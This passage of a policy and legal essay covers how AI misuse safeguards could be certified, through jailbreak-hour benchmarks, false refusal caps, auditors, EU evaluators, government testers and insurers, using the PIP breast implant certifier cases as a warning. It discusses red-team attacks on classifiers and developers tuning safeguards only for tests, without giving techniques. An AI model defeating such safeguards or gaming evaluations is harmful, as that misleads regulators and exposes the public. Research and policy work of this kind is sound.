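The regulator would also have to update the benchmark much more often than every eight years. Governments, developers and independent experts could negotiate the test, the cap on false refusals and the formula for the required level, perhaps every two years. A testing body would then run the test every three months and publish the new required level without further negotiation. If a leading developer improved its safeguards just after one test, the improvement would show up in the next test within three months, and competitors would then have six months to match it. The total delay would be about nine months, compared with 12.2 years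 for industrial emissions.

The revised emissions directive lets authorities allow for measurement uncertainty when they check compliance, but only up to the uncertainty of the measuring method. Measurements of red-team hours are so uncertain that the same allowance would let almost every service pass. The testing body would therefore need many testers per service, and the regulator should act only on large differences. B's two-hour shortfall against C would not justify a fine, but A's result of two hours against D's 40 might.

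### The same safeguards on the TeleTrusT chart

TeleTrusT would approach the five services differently. Its chart rates a measure by how widely experts recognise it and how far it has been proven in practice. The TeleTrusT guideline covers IT security, so the placements below are estimates of where a panel using its method might put AI safeguards.

| Safeguard | Proof in practice | Recognition by experts | Likely level |
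|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | High: major chatbots have used it for years | High as one layer, low as the only protection | Generally accepted rules |
| Input and output classifiers | Medium to high: in large services, with published tests | High | State of the art |
| Account vetting | Medium: long use in banking, but recent for access to AI models | Medium | State of the art, near market entry |

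On this chart, A falls short because it has no classifier, and it also falls short under the hours-based rules. The two methods give different results for B. It has refusal training and a classifier, so a panel that scored types of safeguard would treat it the same as D, although the experts broke B in 10 hours and D in 40.

The new attack would widen the disagreement. Classifiers would still be well recognised and widely used, so they would keep their place on the chart at least until the panel met again, even though an expert could defeat each of them in under three hours. The chart would also undervalue a new kind of safeguard. If a sixth service reached 80 hours with a method few experts had heard of, a panel might place that method near the bottom, while the hours-based rule would make the service the new leader.

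Account vetting is the main reason to favour the chart. The experts in the example have working accounts, so their hours do not measure how hard it is for a banned user to return. Suppose C vets its users and D does not. If testers would have been banned three times while breaking C, and each new account took 10 hours to obtain, the time penalty proposed in the example safety case would raise C's result from 12 hours to 42. D would stay at about 40 hours if a banned user could open a new account in minutes, and C would become the best usable service.

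The chart can therefore help a regulator decide which layers every service should have, including layers that a jailbreak test misses. To judge how well those layers work, the regulator needs both the hours, including the time penalty for bans, and the false refusal rate.

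## Who could certify compliance

Expert hours and false refusal rates are useful to a regulator or a court only if it can trust whoever measured them. In the EU, makers of high-risk medical devices hire private companies to certify their products, and AI developers could do the same for their safeguards. Private certification can fail badly, as it did in a scandal over breast implants.

### Eight visits to an implant factory

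Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, could sell its implants only after a "notified body" had assessed it. Notified bodies are certifiers, mostly private, that EU governments consider competent for this work. PIP hired a German one, TÜV Rheinland, which examined the design file and the quality system (PIP's procedures for making and checking its implants) and returned for regular audits. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen) counts eight visits between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced all of them in advance and never physically inspected an implant.

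From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had PIP implants. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued the certifier.

According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, PIP's own records showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the database but not the figures for the approved gel, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department. Employees hid the industrial gel only when they heard an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud. Asking the supplier of the approved gel would have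 confirmed it.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) states that the company's legal role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts found TÜV Rheinland to be a victim of PIP's fraud. Even if both points are true, patients can still be unprotected, because a certifier that checks only procedures can catch a dishonest firm only by noticing inconsistencies in its records.

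*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) concerned a German patient who had her implants removed and sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a product may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left the question of when a careless one must compensate them to national law.

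Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017. In *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), however, it revived a claim by a health insurer that had paid for further operations on 26 women, and sent the case back to a lower court. It held that patients have no rights under the contract between manufacturer and certifier, but may be able to sue the certifier for breaking rules meant to protect them.

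French courts have gone further. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability. The court accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. Two years later it awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

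In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault but cancelled the 2021 order to pay damages. The appeal court had blamed the certifier for implants sold since April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the November 2004 audit at which the auditors should have noticed the missing gel. Another court had to work out the damages. French courts again held in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

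Checking one record against another would work for a chatbot too. Suppose a developer tells its certifier that a person reviews every flagged account, but the logs show 20,000 flagged accounts in a month and the review team can review only 2,000. The certifier should investigate the mismatch, which it can notice without understanding how the classifier works.

The law should also hold AI certifiers to a stricter duty than the one the Court of Justice found. It should require unannounced tests even when there are no warning signs, because a developer could tighten a classifier just for a test, as Volkswagen did with its pollution controls.

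### Private certifiers with a government licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private certifiers for AI. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue it in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability) over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers that did not take part could still be sued as they can now.

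Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity, and points out that a fraud victim cannot sue the phone company. Ball also objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would otherwise write the first standards, and that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims. The telephone comparison is weaker if a chatbot wrote a murder plan, as one of the suits against OpenAI alleges, because a phone company only carries what its customers say.

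If developers can choose their certifier, certifiers may compete by being lenient. Ball's main safeguard against this is collective punishment. If a certifier ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it has certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency. The commission would also audit certifiers periodically and decide whether to renew their licences.

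The threat of revocation works only if developers think the commission might carry it out. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $3 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $50 million. If the chance of revocation is 2% a year, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer does better with the lax certifier. At 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, and the developer does better with a careful one. But in an industry with five large developers and two certifiers, one revocation could remove protection from half the industry in a day, and a commission might hesitate to do that. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. Fines for the certifier would be a useful addition because they would be easier to impose.

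Ball acknowledges that keeping certifiers independent is another difficulty. The people who know how to test these models often come from the companies that build them and may still hold shares. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

The proposal also doesn't specify how strong safeguards must be. The commission would judge whether an applicant is technically able to certify developers, but would have no broad power to make rules. One certifier could require safeguards to withstand 12 hours of expert effort without a universal jailbreak, while another required 40, and both certificates would give the same protection. Ball hopes competition will produce better ways of testing, and it may. But if the law is to reward developers for reaching the state of the art, the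 commission has to set a minimum that every certifier must apply.

Victims would find it harder to win compensation. If OpenAI had held such a certificate, Vandana Joshi would have to prove at least gross negligence, rather than just ordinary carelessness or a defect. Ball offers two softer versions. One would limit full protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. The other would replace immunity with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut.

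California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar design. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have chosen the private certifiers, and certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that May.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would require much less of developers. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A developer that relied on publication alone could gain protection without any outsider testing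 its safeguards.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The law Illinois passed, SB 315, makes audits compulsory and gives developers no immunity in return. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the state's House approved it by 110 votes to none. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it covers large developers of the same size as those covered by California's law. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

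Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues say that it covers compliance with the act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, mentions only the section on frontier AI frameworks. On either reading, the auditor mainly compares what a developer does with what it has promised, so vague promises would help a developer here as they do in California. TÜV Rheinland's audits had a similar weakness. However, a thorough review of internal controls should at least reveal a safeguard that a developer has documented but not implemented.

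The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

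Few firms are likely to have all the skills needed. An accounting firm knows how to sample records but probably not how to jailbreak a model, while most red-teamers have never conducted a formal audit. The act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards, which accountants developed for financial statements, do not specify how many banned accounts to sample or how long an expert should attack a classifier. The first auditors will have to decide much of this themselves.

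The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

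Victims cannot sue under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but they could cite a published audit in an ordinary negligence case. A report that a developer had not done the monitoring it promised would be strong evidence for the claimant. A clean report would help the developer less, especially in a case like Joshi's. The act concerns catastrophic risks on the same scale as California's law, so an auditor might never examine how a developer handles one customer planning a shooting.

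### Evaluators under the EU code

Under the EU's code of practice, external evaluators test models as well as read documents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience with model evaluations and proper information security. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access.

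In return, the developer must provide adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. Without this rule, a developer could watch a red team test its safeguards and block each promising attack before the team had finished developing it.

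An evaluator's financial independence depends partly on how much of its income comes from one developer. An evaluator that earns €1.5 million of its €2 million annual income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy, even if its contract guarantees its freedom to criticise. The code doesn't limit the share of income that can come from one developer. A regulator could set a limit, or it could collect fees from all developers and assign the evaluators itself. Assignment is better because it also stops developers from choosing the evaluator with the easiest test.

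A developer may go ahead without an external evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one. It must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable while few outsiders can test safeguards against biological weapons. But a developer could cause the shortage itself by offering low pay or unreasonable terms, so the AI Office should ask to see the call and the reasons for rejecting each applicant.

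An evaluator's report under the code is not a certificate, because the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but it needs its own experts to do so. The code's drafters wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Government testers

The same drafters cited the UK AI Security Institute as a model for recruiting such experts. It approaches leading researchers directly and pays much more than is usual in government. Its testers are clearly skilled, having broken the safeguards of every system they examined. But the drafters noted that the institute has no regulation to enforce. A developer can withhold a model from it, as Anthropic did with its September model.

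The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

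On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The immediate reason seems to have been a jailbreak that Fable 5's new classifier was later trained to block. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system, which is fair because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for more than two weeks will not treat the next request as purely voluntary.

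A government can block a release, which no private certifier can do, but allowing a release is different from certifying its safeguards. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Fable 5 returned because its safeguards had reached some required level or because Anthropic had closed one gap. A court should not treat a release allowed under an undisclosed framework as proof of state-of-the-art protection. The secrecy is also unfair to the next developer, which has to guess what the government will accept.

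Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute, but people disagree about who should do the testing. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

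The best argument for allowing unlicensed evaluators is that good evaluators are scarce, and a slow licensing process could shut out small research groups. The risk is that developers would hire whoever was easiest to satisfy. Licensing doesn't guarantee competent evaluation either, since TÜV Rheinland had official approval when it certified the maker of the defective PIP breast implants. A sensible law would let anyone test a model and publish the results, but would give legal protection only to developers whose evaluator had a licence. The government should be able to withdraw the licence of an evaluator that repeatedly missed weaknesses others could find.

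### Standards bodies and insurers

Companies can already get a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, and private certifiers check whether a company meets them. The certificate helps customers who want to know that someone is in charge of AI risks. It does not show how long an expert needs to break a chatbot's safeguards, because the standard covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well a particular classifier performs.

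Standards can have more legal effect in the EU. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain that a product built to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the essential legal requirements, and that most manufacturers use this route. No such standard exists yet for misuse safeguards on general-purpose models. If European standards bodies write one, they will have to decide whether to require particular procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, or particular results on a test. Only a standard that requires test results could be used to answer the question in a case like Joshi's.

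Insurers have an advantage over other certifiers because they lose their own money if they overestimate a customer's safeguards. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The American start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. These products mainly protect businesses that build or use AI tools against errors such as invented answers or leaked data. They are not designed to compensate the victims of an attack planned with a chatbot.

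That kind of cover would be hard to price. Insurers set premiums from past claims, but there have been few successful suits over misuse. One universal jailbreak could also lead to many claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen independently. An insurer would normally cap its payout, so it would have no financial reason to care about losses above the cap. Insurers could help more with ordinary misuse such as fraud, where losses are smaller and more frequent, so a few years of claims might show which safeguards work.

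### Dividing the work

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Legal power | Liability if careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private certifier, as Ball proposes | By agreement with the developer | Likely to come partly from industry | Developer chooses the certifier | Can withdraw the developer's legal protection | Would depend on the statute and state law |
| Illinois auditor | Through an audit the law requires | Must include frontier safety | Developer chooses and pays, within limits | None; the attorney general enforces | Unsettled |
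| Evaluator under the EU code | Adequate access, sometimes without safeguards | Must be experienced in the risk | No dependence on the developer | None; the AI Office enforces | National law |
| Government institute | Mostly voluntary | High at the UK institute | Free of developers, but exposed to politics | None in the UK; export controls in the US | Hard to sue |
| Insurer | By contract | Still developing | Has its own money at stake | Can refuse cover | Pays claims up to the policy limit |

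Liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful, but a small certifier could not pay the damages from a large disaster. If all 13,456 women whose claims the French court accepted in 2021 received the average later awarded to the 13, the total would be about €223 million. That could bankrupt a red-teaming firm with 50 employees, and fear of such a bill might keep good firms out of the business. A legislature could require certifiers to carry insurance and cap their liability at the insured amount, with no cap for those that knowingly passed unsafe safeguards. A federal institute would be harder to sue than a private firm, because American law shields the government from many claims over its officials' judgments.

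Different people should do the testing and the auditing. Red-teamers can measure how long the safeguards withstand attack on a given day. Auditors can check whether the developer used the same safeguards for the rest of the year, and whether anyone reviewed the accounts that the classifiers flagged. The regulator should assign the red-teamers, set the level they test against and decide whether the developer has passed. A government institute could repeat a sample of the tests without warning, which would also show how reliable the private testers were.

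### What a certificate should do in court

A legislature can make a certificate conclusive, so that a certified developer wins unless an exception applies. It can instead have the certificate create a presumption of compliance, which the claimant may rebut, or leave it as evidence for the judge or jury to weigh.

Ball's full safe harbour is close to the first option. It offers developers certainty, which gives them a strong reason to accept audits they could otherwise avoid. But a court could not correct a certifier's honest mistake. In the implant case, patients could have used an exception for deceit, but only after investigators uncovered a fraud that had lasted more than seven years. People harmed because a developer's safeguards were merely careless could not use that exception.

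A presumption of compliance can be rebutted. Suppose an evaluator certifies a chatbot in January and an attacker uses it in March. The claimant could rebut the presumption by showing that the developer had loosened the classifier in February, or that the attacker used a jailbreak the developer had known about for weeks. The claimant's experts would need the full test report and the developer's logs to show this. If they could see only a redacted summary, the presumption would be almost as hard to overcome as immunity. Courts should therefore let them examine these documents in confidence.

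A certificate is stronger evidence if the certifier rarely passes bad safeguards. Suppose half of all services are good, meaning their safeguards reach the required level. If a lax certifier passes 95% of the good services and 40% of the bad ones, a service it certifies has a 70% chance of being good. If a strict certifier passes 80% of the good services and 5% of the bad ones, the chance is 94%. If a certifier passes every service, the chance stays at 50%. A court should ask how many applicants a certifier has turned down, and how the services it passed performed when someone else tested them.

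Nobody has such a record for AI safeguards yet, so for now a certificate should count only as evidence of compliance. The GDPR treats certification similarly. A presumption of compliance would be reasonable once independent retests showed that certifiers rarely pass weak safeguards. Even then, it should lapse when the developer makes a major change to the safeguards, or when the grace period for fixing them against a newly published attack runs out. Failing to get a certificate should not by itself prove negligence, especially while there are few certifiers. Ohio's data security law applies the same principle to companies without a recognised security program.

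The certificate should also protect a developer only against claims about what the certifier tested. An evaluator might find that experts need 40 hours to get ChatGPT to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI could fairly use that result in its defense if someone sued it over a biological attack. The result would not help it against Joshi, who alleges that nobody at the company looked at months of messages from one user.
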